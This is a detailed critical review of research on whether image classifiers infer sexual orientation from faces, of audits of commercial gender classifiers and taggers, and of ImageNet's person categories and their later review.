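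Leuner checked some of the habits in the American survey. Reviewers who could not see anyone's orientation marked each picture for facial hair and eyewear. They found facial hair on 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men. By the formula for yes-or-no habits, that gap alone would give a success rate of only 56.5%. Leuner then retrained the VGG-Face model on a sample in which half of each group had facial hair, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. So the model's accuracy did not depend mainly on whether a man had facial hair. The check is weaker evidence about beard style, because it counted short stubble and a full beard as the same thing.

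The eyewear check provides almost no evidence about whether the classifiers use glasses as a cue. Gay and straight men in this dataset were equally likely to wear glasses (20%), so balancing the groups for eyewear removed no difference between them. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but too few straight women wore them for Leuner to run the test.

Leuner had only six pictures for testing the effect of make-up. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two portraits, one styled to look stereotypically straight and the other stereotypically gay. The portraits differed in camera angle, glasses, the men's facial hair and Mitchell's make-up. Each of Leuner's three models gave both portraits of a person the same label. Leuner puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512 and concludes that the models are "invariant" to such changes.

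Three people are a small sample for that conclusion. The 1 in 512 figure is correct only if each label is an independent coin flip, but the models learned from the same photographs, and VGG-Face is designed to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person. A model that labelled everybody straight would pass the test too. Leuner also concedes that similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes may have helped the blurred model. At most, the test is some evidence that glasses or eyeshadow alone won't change a label.

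### What a blurred portrait still contains

Leuner's most informative result comes from blurring each face to a five-by-five grid of colours. A model given these 25 patches did as well as the model given measurements of the face. Nobody could find a jaw or a nose in such a picture, but a wide face or a dark beard would still change some of the patches, so Leuner's statement that it contains no information about shape is slightly too strong. When Leuner blurred each face to a single colour, accuracy with one photograph fell to barely above chance.

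Above-chance accuracy on dating portraits is not, by itself, evidence about facial structure. Such evidence would have to show that structure adds predictive information after accounting for brightness and colour, and neither Leuner nor Wang and Kosinski showed this. Structure could still contribute, since a photograph can contain both kinds of information.

Leuner found that straight women and gay men had brighter faces, and suggested make-up, professional lighting, filters, different phones, or a difference in skin as possible reasons. Leuner also did not control for race. If the three websites had different mixes of white and Asian users, colour would help the model for a reason unrelated to orientation.

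Dawei Wang (2022), who is not Kosinski's co-author of the same surname, tested self-presentation more directly in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*. Gay people in the dating-site pictures were more likely than straight people to wear glasses, and gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. Wang then covered more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. A classifier using only that border, which contained no part of the face, still predicted orientation significantly better than chance. So did a classifier using only three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in a blurred image.

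"Significantly better than chance" can mean only slightly better when the sample is large, and the three colour numbers may not have beaten Leuner's single-colour images by much. But any success with the border is a problem for Kosinski and Wang, who published heatmaps in which the classifier used the face and ignored the background. A heatmap shows which parts of a picture one classifier used, but it cannot show that the other parts were uninformative, or that the brightness of a cheek comes from the skin rather than the lighting.

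Kosinski and Wang list the studies by Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications. That is fair if the claim is that software can sort dating portraits by sexual orientation, but the two studies are mostly evidence against a claim about faces.

### Evidence from human judges

Psychologists had already been debating which cues people use to judge sexual orientation. In *Inferences About Sexual Orientation*, Cox, Devine and colleagues (2016) ran five experiments in which participants judged invented characters. Each character combined a real gay or straight person's face with details such as a career or an interest in fashion. Participants readily used stereotypes about these details. They also seemed to get some information from the faces, but the researchers noticed that the gay men and lesbians had posted higher-quality photographs. When the photographs were of equal quality, participants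 could not tell who was gay, according to UW–Madison, where Cox worked.

Cox and colleagues call gaydar a myth that makes stereotyping seem acceptable. In their experiment, participants stereotyped more than a control group when they were led to believe in gaydar, and less when they were told that "gaydar" is another word for stereotyping.

Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, replied that the flaw was in Cox's photographs, not in the field as a whole. They had people rate the quality of 13 sets of pictures from their own earlier research. Quality did not differ significantly in eight sets, straight people had the better pictures in four, and gay people had the better pictures in only one. Eleven of their 61 studies had used laboratory photographs of gay and straight men taken under identical conditions. They also noted that Cox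 had matched the pictures for quality by reducing the sample to a small size, which makes a weak effect easy to miss.

This is a good answer on photo quality, but it leaves hairstyle and expression open. A 2012 experiment by Tabak and Zayas came closer to isolating the face. As Gelman and colleagues describe it, the researchers left out anyone with make-up, glasses or facial hair, removed the hair and ears, and turned the pictures grey. The students who judged the pictures still beat chance, so something other than grooming was probably helping them. Because the pictures came from Facebook, it could have been a smile or a look in the eyes as easily as bone structure.

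Facial bone structure is one cue the classifiers might have used, but researchers disagree about how it differs between gay and straight men. Wang and Kosinski described gay men as having narrower jaws and longer noses. Valentova, Kleisner and colleagues (2014) measured facial shape in *Shape differences between the faces of homosexual and heterosexual men* and reported that gay men had wider and shorter faces, shorter noses and rather massive, rounded jaws, "a mosaic of both feminine and masculine features". The study found significant differences, so it is evidence for some link between facial shape and sexual orientation, though it is evidence against the link that the hormone theory predicts. Calling Bullshit calls for three-dimensional scans because a flat picture loses too much information, so neither set of measurements would meet its standard of proof.

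Gelman and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call the fallacy of decontextualised measurement. Gaydar began as a way for gay people to recognise one another through dress, voice, topics of conversation and meeting places, often while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. An experiment that removes this context, uses a set of faces in which half belong to gay people, and requires a yes-or-no answer is studying a different task. Any remaining accuracy may come from traces of these social signals, even though it can look like evidence of an underlying essence. Gelman and colleagues would at least let a classifier answer "unsure".

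They also propose running the same software on other pairs of groups: English and French people, driving-licence photographs from two states, or the users of two straight dating sites. The last pair would have been a useful control for Leuner. If software could separate the users of two straight sites with an AUC of 65%, the 68% for gay and straight men from different sites would mean very little.

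### Whether the cue matters for privacy

Kosinski and Wang reply that the risk to privacy remains even if every cue comes from grooming or fashion. Kosinski now attaches little importance to the face itself. In a 2021 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, mainly about predicting political views, Kosinski said that facial images contain many factors "that are not biological", including self-presentation, image quality and head orientation. Kosinski argued that if liberals started wearing cowboy hats, an algorithm would soon learn to disregard the hats.

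The reply is right about pictures that people choose and post themselves. Someone compiling a list from dating profiles has no reason to care whether a score comes from the face or from something else in the picture. Dawei Wang's results suggest that the problem is somewhat worse, because blurring or masking a face doesn't reliably protect the person. Wang concludes that companies and governments should bear the burden of protecting people.

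Unlike classifiers that use other cues, one that recognises a gay-only website's image compression poses no threat to people who aren't on that website, and those who are on it have already disclosed what the classifier would reveal. This cue may account for some of the accuracy Leuner reported, but probably for less of Wang and Kosinski's, because they took their gay and straight photos from the same site.

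The privacy risk of a photograph also depends on which cues the classifiers use. If they use facial bone structure, any government with a passport database could search it for gay people. If they use beards, lighting and smiles, a passport photograph with a blank expression and flat lighting would reveal much less than a dating profile. The privacy warning applies in both cases, though to very different numbers of people, so it is not evidence of a biological difference.

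In *Internalized Homophobia Influences Perceptions of Men's Sexual Orientation*, Tskhay and Rule (2015) found that more closeted gay men tended to look straighter to other people. They photographed 78 gay men in a laboratory with neutral expressions, standard lighting and a fixed distance from the camera, and asked each how open he was with family, friends and colleagues. Then 49 people rated the faces from "straight" to "gay". The correlation between openness and looking gay was 0.26. Closeted men may groom themselves more conventionally, or men who don't fit the stereotype may find it easier to stay in the closet, a possibility that Tskhay and Rule raise. Either way, software trained on openly gay men would probably miss more of the closeted men, who have the most to lose from being identified. However, a classifier might find cues that the human raters didn't.

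Kosinski and Wang expect their findings to extend beyond white Americans because they think similar biological, developmental and cultural factors affect other ethnic groups. The cultural part of this claim is doubtful. The American survey found that the link between beards and orientation disappears among men in their forties, so there is little reason to expect it to hold in Cairo or Jakarta. People in countries that punish gay sex also have strong reason to avoid any style that others associate with being gay. Leuner's sample covered many countries but mixed them together, so it can't show whether a classifier trained on photos from one country would work in another.

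### A study that could separate the explanations

In the best design, researchers would photograph consenting people in a laboratory and also collect the pictures that the same people post online. The laboratory photographs would all use the same camera, distance and lighting, and everyone would have a neutral expression, hair tied back, and no make-up or glasses. Three-dimensional scans would distinguish the shape of a face from the effects of the angle at which it was photographed. Few volunteers would shave their beards for a study, but the researchers could restrict one analysis to clean-shaven men.

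If accuracy held up in the laboratory pictures, facial structure would be a serious explanation. If it fell to chance there but stayed high in the same people's own pictures, self-presentation would explain the accuracy. Recruiting everyone in the same way would remove the website as a cue. Repeating the work in several countries, and testing each country's classifier on volunteers from the others, would show whether any cue works across countries, as one based on a common biological difference should and one based on local fashion mostly should not.

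Some of the data for such a study already exist. The laboratory collection behind *Emotion and Gender Typicality Cue Sexual Orientation Differently in Women and Men* supplied neutral portraits of 132 gay men and 66 lesbians, with straight people of similar age and ethnicity for comparison. That is enough for experiments with human raters, but small for training a classifier with hundreds of inputs. Volunteers would also be unrepresentative. Ten of the men who came to Tskhay and Rule's laboratory declined to be photographed, and a study in a country where gay people face prison would lose far more participants, or should never begin. A successful study would also produce a classifier that works on passport photographs.

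## Audits of commercial gender classifiers and image taggers

A developer who uses a commercial gender classifier or image tagger sends a picture to the company's servers and gets labels back, usually without seeing the training pictures or the full label vocabulary. Researchers can still audit the service by sending it pictures of people whose gender they know from another source and checking whether the labels match. The main audit to include non-binary people is still Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker's, published in 2019.

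### Ten services with two genders or none

Scheuerman and colleagues began by reading the documentation and marketing of ten services and trying each one on stock pictures of people, animals and objects. Eight had a gender classifier: Amazon, Baseapp, Betaface, Clarifai, Face++, IBM, Kairos and Microsoft. Google and Imagga did not.

All eight classifiers had only two gender values. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. Clarifai called its field "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". This better describes what a photograph can show, but Clarifai still had no value for someone who looks like both or neither.

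Some services also returned a confidence score, and the score for the chosen gender never fell below 0.5. This follows from the arithmetic of two options. Kairos, for example, returned one score for each gender, and the two added up to 1:

$$p_{\text{female}} + p_{\text{male}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max(p_{\text{female}},\, p_{\text{male}}) \ge 0.5$$

Even a score of 0.5 therefore can't mean "neither". Baseapp, Face++ and Microsoft returned no score, so a developer using them could not tell a confident "female" label from one that was no better than chance.

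Amazon, Google and IBM left race and ethnicity out of their face analysis, while Clarifai, Kairos and Face++ included them. A gender field is therefore optional too, and Scheuerman and colleagues argue that the designers' decision to include one and give it two values matters more than any fault in the algorithm. The comparison supports their point that this was a decision, but it doesn't show the designers' reasons. The researchers say that finding those out would require talking to the designers.

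### Accuracy by hashtag

For the second phase, the researchers needed pictures of people who had stated their own gender. Seven acquaintances, all of them queer, trans or non-binary, suggested 24 gender terms. The researchers picked seven of these that were common on Instagram and had a fairly clear meaning, and collected 350 portraits for each hashtag, 2,450 in all. They kept only clear pictures of a single face, at least three-quarters visible and not heavily filtered.

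Scheuerman and colleagues ran the portraits through services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They left out some other services on ethical grounds, including Face++, which reserved the right to use customers' pictures for its own research. Google had no gender classifier, so the accuracy figures cover the other four. Each figure is a true positive rate, the share of portraits under a hashtag that got the expected label. The researchers expected "male" for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman.

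| Service | #man | #transman | #woman | #transwoman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4% | 61.7% | 99.4% | 90.6% | – |
| Clarifai | 98.3% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 77.4% | – |
| IBM | 97.4% | 71.4% | 98.6% | 94.3% | – |
| Microsoft | 99.4% | 72.8% | 100.0% | 87.1% | – |
| Average | 97.6% | 70.5% | 98.3% | 87.3% | – |

The published table lists 100 pictures for Microsoft under #woman and 350 everywhere else, so the 100 may be a misprint. With 350 pictures, a figure near 70% could vary by chance by about five percentage points either way. Every service's gap between #man and #transman is far larger than that.

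Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training pictures included few trans people and a narrower range of faces for "male" than for "female", though they couldn't see those pictures. Another possibility they mention is that the trans women in the sample presented themselves more conventionally than the trans men.

The differences between services suggest that trans men's low scores depend partly on where each company's software sets the boundary between "male" and "female". Amazon did better on #woman than on #man, and much better on #transwoman than on #transman, as it would if it tended to label less typical faces "female". Clarifai did slightly better on #man than on #woman, and almost equally well on the two trans hashtags, with 271 and 266 correct out of 350. IBM's classifier labelled a man in drag "female", while Microsoft's labelled the same picture "male". When Scheuerman,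 a man with long hair, submitted his own portrait, half the services returned "female", according to CU Boulder's account of the audit, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*.

The table has dashes for #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender because their 0% accuracy follows from the labels the classifiers can output and didn't need to be counted. The researchers could have reported it at the end of phase one. More varied training pictures might raise the 70.5% accuracy for trans men, but not the 0%.

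CU Boulder blurs this difference by listing non-binary people as "mischaracterized 100% of the time" directly after the measured rates. It also says the systems get a transgender person's gender wrong more than a third of the time. The average error was about 13% for #transwoman and 30% for #transman, and only Amazon's result for trans men (38%) exceeded a third. If the three non-binary hashtags are also counted as transgender, the average error is 68%.

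### Taggers that returned both "woman" and "man"

The researchers examined the taggers less formally. They ran 100 posts per hashtag through all five services and searched the returned words by hand for gendered terms. This produced examples and patterns rather than error rates.

A company's tagger and classifier often gave different results for the same picture. Amazon's classifier gave one picture a score of 0.992 for "female", while its tagger gave the word "female" a score of 0.612. Taggers also returned words that seem to exclude each other. For a woman with long dark hair and a low-cut red dress, Microsoft's tagger returned "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". For a muscular trans man with glasses, Microsoft's classifier correctly returned "male", but its tagger returned both "man" and "woman".

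The taggers' gendered labels did not reliably match conventional signs of gender. Microsoft's tagger returned "woman" and Google's returned "lady" for a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, as a stereotype would predict. But Microsoft's returned "boy" for a thin blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick.

Many nouns also had a specifically feminine form, such as "actress", "starlet", "heroine" and "women's shorts". Scheuerman and colleagues found only two masculine equivalents, IBM's "muscle man" and "male person". A vocabulary like this makes men the default and women the exception. It has no specific term for people who are neither, although a tagger can return "person" or "human" for anyone.

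A list with both "man" and "woman" in it is unlikely to be an attempt to describe someone non-binary, because each word has its own detector and nothing in the software draws a conclusion from the pair. The two examples above were of a woman and a trans man, so the pair doesn't single out non-binary people. If it carried information about non-binary gender, it should appear more often under #nonbinary than under #woman, but Scheuerman and colleagues did not publish the counts needed to check this.

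The absence of gendered words in a model's output is not a reliable sign that someone is non-binary either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which used an openly available vision-language model rather than a commercial tagger, set aside 302,829 generated pictures in which the model could not determine anyone's gender. The researchers inspected a sample to see whether these pictures showed people who looked non-binary, and found people in shadow, small or blurred figures, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures.

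### What people had written about themselves

The Instagram posts came with captions, so Scheuerman and colleagues could compare the classifiers' labels with what people said about their own gender. They reworded the quotations to stop anyone tracing the users. One #genderqueer user declared the page a non-binary zone and told readers not to use "girl" or "she". A #nonbinary user described inner turmoil about wearing make-up because people associate it with women. Every gender classifier returned "female" for both users.

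The services analysed only the pictures, so the captions could not have changed these results. The results show how far a label can be from a person's own account, but not whether the software can use such an account. Clues inside the picture come closer to testing that. An #agender person wore a T-shirt reading "not cis", meaning that the wearer's gender is not the one assigned at birth. Amazon returned "female" and the other three services returned "male". For a shirtless trans man with visible scars from chest surgery, only Amazon returned "female". Microsoft returned the wrong gender for a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, presumably of testosterone.

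A friend would probably have understood the clues in these pictures, but a classifier that crops each picture to the face never processes a clue such as a T-shirt.

Some binary labels agreed with the captions. Microsoft returned "lady" and Clarifai returned "girl" for a trans woman who wrote that she was having a hard day with dysphoria (distress about one's gendered body or how others treat it). Scheuerman and colleagues think such labels might be welcome. But Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai returned the wrong gender for another trans woman, who had complained that someone in a shop called her "sir" after she spent an hour getting ready.

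### The same portraits in six taggers

Instagram portraits differ in lighting, clothes and setting, any of which might affect a tagger. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, removed most of that variation by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for psychology experiments. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt and looks straight at the camera. The people in the portraits had described themselves as women (307) or men (290).

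The researchers counted a tagger as identifying a woman if it returned more feminine than masculine words, and a man if it returned more masculine ones. "Neither" means it returned no gendered words or equal numbers of feminine and masculine ones.

| Tagger | Different feminine words | Different masculine words | Identified as women | Identified as men | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 | 1 | 329 | 67 | 201 |
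| Clarifai | 2 | 5 | 128 | 359 | 110 |
| Google | 1 | 3 | 10 | 148 | 439 |
| Imagga | 1 | 4 | 1 | 465 | 131 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 3 | 13 | 434 | 150 |
| IBM | 7 | 5 | 127 | 141 | 329 |

Imagga's tagger identified only one of 307 women as a woman. It tagged one of the women whose portraits appear in the paper with "beard", "man" and "handsome". Microsoft's tagger returned "necktie" for three of the printed portraits, although everyone was wearing a T-shirt. Both taggers did poorly on easy pictures of people who fit the two gender categories, so there is little reason to expect them to make subtle distinctions about people who don't.

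The counting rule may exaggerate some of the differences, because a tagger with four feminine words and one masculine word will more easily return a majority of feminine words, whatever it detects. Even so, the number of faces counted as women ranges from 1 to 329 across the same 597 faces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that taggers detect a fixed property of the face.

In the follow-up study *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) pasted the same portraits onto eight backgrounds. Without a background, Clarifai's tagger had identified 128 people as women. In front of a wedding-dress shop, it identified 370 people as women, at least 63 of whom were men. In front of a mechanic's garage, it identified 17. The faces and T-shirts had not changed, so the background alone produced the difference.

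Amazon's tagger mostly stopped returning gendered words when the pictures had a background. It identified 9 women in the dress shop and none in the garage, where the number of men it identified rose from 67 to 208. Taggers return a limited number of words per picture, so words for the setting may have displaced words for the person. That could explain why Amazon's tagger returned few gendered words for the dress shop, but not the extra men in the garage or the extra women in Clarifai's results.

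Stereotyped backgrounds sometimes made the output more accurate. Clarifai's tagger identified women more accurately against all four backgrounds the researchers had chosen as feminine. Barlas and colleagues treat this as a conflict between accuracy and fairness. A tagger that associates women with wedding dresses will often be right about people in dress shops, but it will be wrong about the same people working in a garage.

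### Labels that are correct but selective

A tagger can also mislead when all its labels are correct. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job and pose in similar clothes. People also checked Google's labels on 9,250 pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter, and generally agreed with the labels. But in the portraits, Google's tagger returned about three times as many words for physical traits for women as for men (5.3 against 1.8), and about one and a half times as many words for occupations for men as for women (4.7 against 3).

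The taggers also used different words for women and men. Google's labeled women "girl" and men "gentleman", and Amazon's labeled some of the women "kid", although nobody in the sample was younger than 34. Google's tagger applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half the women but very few of the men, although most of the men were not bald.

A tagger can return only a small share of the true descriptions of any picture. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore compare how often a label appears for women and for men when what it describes is equally common in both sets of pictures. An accuracy test checks only the labels that appear, so it would have missed the uneven labeling, and it would also miss the absence of a label for non-binary people.

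Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, found that later versions of Amazon's and Clarifai's products used the same two gender labels. They tested the products on 400 pictures, half of people with Down syndrome, with equal numbers of males and females in each half. Both classifiers were right for 85% of the males with Down syndrome. For other males, Amazon's was right for 94% and Clarifai's for 97%. All the males with Down syndrome whom the software labelled female were children or teenagers. In about 5% of pictures of males with Down syndrome, the classifiers were wrong with at least 99% confidence, the threshold Amazon recommends for sensitive uses.

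Both taggers also used gendered words. Each picture showed only one person, but some were tagged both "Man" and "Woman", or both "Boy" and "Girl". Rondina and colleagues attribute this to general confusion in how the taggers assign such words. Their study had no non-binary category, so its double labels are further evidence that such pairs occur among people whom researchers have recorded as male or female.

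### Whether any tagger returned an orientation or non-binary word

None of these audits reports a commercial tagger returning a word for a sexual orientation or a non-binary gender. But the evidence is limited, and there is much less of it on orientation than on gender.

For non-binary terms, the best evidence comes from Scheuerman and colleagues, who read the labels that taggers gave to 300 posts under #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They describe the gendered labels as typically binary and mention no exception. They report seeing "man", "male" and "boy" but never "trans man". If a tagger used a non-binary term for just one in a hundred such pictures, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

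Kyriakou and colleagues provide some indirect support. They sorted each tagger's words by theme, and for five of the six taggers, the counts of feminine and masculine words add up to the total count of gendered words. For IBM, the sum is one more than the total, probably because one word was counted as both. This leaves no gendered words that are neither feminine nor masculine. However, as they acknowledge, nobody in their portraits had a recorded gender other than man or woman.

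No audit set out to look for sexual orientation labels. Scheuerman and colleagues searched the output only for gendered words. Kyriakou and colleagues sorted all the words they received, and their demographic themes were gender, age and race, which suggests that no orientation words turned up. But their portraits showed no partners, flags or weddings, so even a tagger with orientation words in its vocabulary would have been unlikely to return one.

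The closest label to a sexual one in these studies is "sexy". In Kyriakou and colleagues' tests, Clarifai's tagger applied "sexy", "pretty" and "attractive" only to women. Rondina and colleagues later found "sexy" only on pictures that the gender classifier had labelled female. The word describes an onlooker's attraction to the person in the picture, not that person's own sexual orientation. Its one-sided use suggests that whoever labelled the training pictures had in mind an onlooker attracted to women, although it could also reflect the kind of pictures people post with that word.

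A word that never appears in a tagger's output may still be in its vocabulary. The word may have scored too low to be shown, or the test may not have included a picture that would produce it. Most of these services do not list every possible tag in their documentation, so an outside audit cannot prove that a word is missing from the vocabulary.

### How far the 2019 results still apply

The hashtags in the 2019 audit are a better guide to gender identity than an annotator's guess, but they overlap, and many posts had two or more of them. A trans man may write #man, and someone who writes #transman may also be non-binary, which would make "male" only partly right. Scheuerman and colleagues say this and call their assumption that trans men belong under "male" a limitation. People who publicly label their portraits #transman may also look different from trans men who don't mention being trans,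 and the audit has no data on the second group.

The researchers chose clear pictures to give the software ideal conditions, so the results for all four measured hashtags would probably be worse on security footage. They did not examine skin tone, although earlier audits had found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. They deleted the pictures to protect the people in them, so nobody can rerun the test on the same pictures to see what has improved.

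Google removed gendered labels from its tagger, and other services have changed too. When Rondina and colleagues chose services to test for a paper they presented in 2023, Microsoft's face service no longer offered gender recognition and IBM had retired its product. Of the five services in the second phase of the 2019 audit, only Amazon and Clarifai then had a gender classifier.

Newer audits have not replaced the old figures. Quaresmini and Zanotti adapted the 2019 table for their evidence about commercial services in 2025. The most recent audit, *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026), compares documents about Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI with 19 recommended practices, one of which is to include a non-binary view of gender. Amazon and Face++ fell short on that practice and on assessing whether a system needs to identify gender at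 all. The audit is useful evidence about what the companies offer in 2026, but Ferreira and Valença ran no test pictures, so it can't show whether the error rate for trans men has changed from 30%.

Researchers also still use the two-value gender field in studies of other subjects. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), which examines how Google's image search represents victims of the Holocaust, used Amazon Rekognition to label each person in the results "male" or "female" and then calculated the share of women for each country. The study describes the binary as a limitation. Its totals still count any non-binary person in those pictures as a man or a woman, and readers cannot tell from the percentages which entries were affected.

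## Inspections of label lists and training sets

Companies rarely publish the full list of labels their taggers can return, but academic researchers often publish whole datasets, so anyone can read the labels, look at the pictures filed under each one, and sometimes find out how a label got on the list. The best-known example is ImageNet, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009. It grew to about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories and became a standard resource for training and testing image software. Of those categories, 2,832 were kinds of person, including "bisexual".

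### How "bisexual" became a class of pictures

ImageNet's builders aimed to illustrate English nouns on a huge scale, and none of them seem to have set out to classify sexual orientation. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review by members of the ImageNet team, explains that the builders took their nouns from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling since 1985. WordNet groups synonyms, defines them, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy in which each is a kind of the one above, as a coffee table is a kind of table. The builders removed any entry whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but "bisexual" remained.

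Software then sent each noun, along with related phrases and translations, to several image search engines. Search engines at the time mostly matched a query to captions and tags, so a search for "bisexual" would have found pictures published next to that word, regardless of who was in them. Only about 10% of search results showed what the noun named.

To remove pictures that didn't match their labels, the builders hired more than 50,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a noun, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing named. The definition of "Burmese cat" describes features a worker can look for in a picture, but the definition of "bisexual" doesn't. Workers also judged only whether the supplied word applied, not which word suited the picture best, and Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer yes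 to such questions.

The builders required more agreement among workers for difficult nouns, but this shrinks a bad category more reliably than it eliminates one. Suppose that $N$ candidate pictures contain no useful evidence, that each worker clicks on any one of them with probability $q$, and that $k$ workers must all agree. If the workers choose independently, the expected number of pictures accepted is

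$$N q^k$$

If each worker has a one-in-three chance of clicking on a picture, four workers would all click on about 12 of 1,000 candidates, and six would all click on one or two. These numbers are invented, and real workers would probably agree more often because they share stereotypes. For example, several people who don't know what a bisexual person looks like may all click on the picture with a rainbow flag.

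Most of the pictures in the category "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and workers had agreed most readily on those. A classifier trained on the category would learn to recognize the costume, and one trained on "bisexual" would learn whatever the accepted pictures had in common.

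A classifier can be accurate even on a category that photographs can't show. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 person categories, with 1,000 pictures in each. It was right 89% of the time for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. No photograph shows such a person, but the category was full of pictures of ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from pictures of people. Overall, the classifier did somewhat better on categories that people find easy to picture (63.8%) than on the others (53%).

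### The person categories

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's person categories for their September 2019 essay *Excavating AI*. They found that "adult body" had two subcategories, "adult male body" and "adult female body". The category "hermaphrodite" was on the branch Person > Sensualist > Bisexual. The word is an outdated and often offensive term for an intersex person, someone born with sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. One of the pictures labeled "hermaphrodite" was of the actor Sigourney Weaver. The person categories also included "closet queen", slang for a gay man who hides his orientation.

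Each entry is supposed to be a kind of the one above it, so the branch classes a bisexual person as a kind of sensualist and an intersex person as a kind of bisexual. The second classification confuses a person's body with whom that person is attracted to. An older biological use of "bisexual", for an organism with both male and female organs, may explain this. The arrangement came from WordNet. Crawford and Paglen compare it to the Library of Congress's old practice of shelving books on gay subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes", which librarians campaigned against until the library changed it in 1972.

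ImageNet's inherited labels probably also explain why nobody reports a "non-binary" category in it. Its builders took the labels only from the nouns in a database begun in 1985, and "non-binary" is an adjective that became common much later. The category's absence is therefore weak evidence that the builders considered non-binary people and decided to leave them out.

Besides criticising individual labels, Crawford and Paglen argue that a training set of this kind depends on the assumption that every concept has a visible essence, so that software can find what "losers" have in common just as it does with apples. They point out that ImageNet had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although a promotion does not change a person's face.

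This is right about what a classifier needs for its labels to mean anything, but less convincing as an account of what the builders believed. A team trying to illustrate thousands of nouns could include both kinds of professor without thinking that they look different. The team also required extra agreement for difficult nouns, which suggests it knew some were hard to picture. "Closet queen" is better evidence of how little anyone checked the list, because the term applies only to people who are trying to hide their orientation.

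### ImageNet Roulette

Few people outside computer science had heard of these categories until Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, a website that ran a classifier trained only on ImageNet's person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the classifier labelled each face the software detected, or the whole picture if it detected none.

Axios' *The world through AI's eye* reported in September 2019 that the site labelled some visitors "woman" or "person" and gave others racist labels. It cited "bisexual" as an example of a training-data label that nobody could determine by looking at a person. The site labelled Barber, a WIRED journalist, "a person of no influence" (Barber 2019). According to Paglen, people were using the site more than a million times a day.

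Some AI experts told the press that the site gave a false impression of ImageNet, which researchers used mainly for recognising objects. Most research relied on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Barber reported that the vast majority of the labels for people were rarely used. Crawford and Paglen had already said in their essay that ImageNet was typically used for recognising objects. Paglen calls the project a provocation in *ImageNet Roulette*.

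The objection is correct. The website's program had to choose among person categories, so its labels don't show what any company's software returned in 2019. But the website did show that the published dataset was enough to build a working program that applied such words to strangers. The categories had been available to download for years, and nothing in the files would have stopped another developer from building a similar program without meaning it as criticism.

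### The ImageNet team's review

On 17 September 2019, while the ImageNet Roulette website was still attracting many visitors, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures, more than half of those in the person categories. According to the team's statement, its review of the dataset had begun in September 2018. The team had blocked downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted its paper in August. ImageNet Roulette may have affected the timing of the announcement, which Smithsonian Magazine called a "reversal", but it didn't prompt the review.

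Twelve graduate students sorted the 2,832 person categories into "offensive", "sensitive" and "safe". Offensive words included slurs and profanity. Sensitive words were those that could cause offence if applied wrongly, and Yang and colleagues give classification by sexual orientation or religion as an example. In their written instructions, they add "Woman" and "Transgender" as examples, and tell the students to treat doubtful cases as unsafe and to ignore whether a label could be predicted from a picture, which the team tested separately.

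For that second test, crowd workers rated how easily each of the safe words brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team recommended against training software on any category that averaged below 4.

| Result of the review | Person categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not visual | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and visual | 158 | 133,697 |

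Only 158 of the 1,239 safe categories passed the ImageNet team's review of its own dataset. The 1,593 unsafe categories included sensitive ones, such as "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", as well as offensive ones. According to the team's statement, 2,394 categories were either safe or sensitive, which implies that about 1,155 of the unsafe categories were sensitive and 438 were offensive.

Another weakness of the visual test, for words about identity, is that it measures how easily people can imagine something, not how reliably they can recognise it. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, although, as Yang and colleagues observe, nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. "Gay" could also score well if people can easily imagine a stereotypical gay man. In an earlier round that included the sensitive categories, 219 words scored above 4, so roughly 60 sensitive words would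 have passed as visual.

Besides using the ratings, Yang and colleagues judged that, of the characteristics US anti-discrimination law protects, only skin colour, gender and age could be seen in pictures. They left sexual orientation out of their annotations. They also warn that "safe" means only that a label's wording isn't offensive, and that the label may still be impossible, useless or unethical to infer from a picture. This caveat is more important than the counts, because an inoffensive word such as "bisexual" can still describe something a picture doesn't show.

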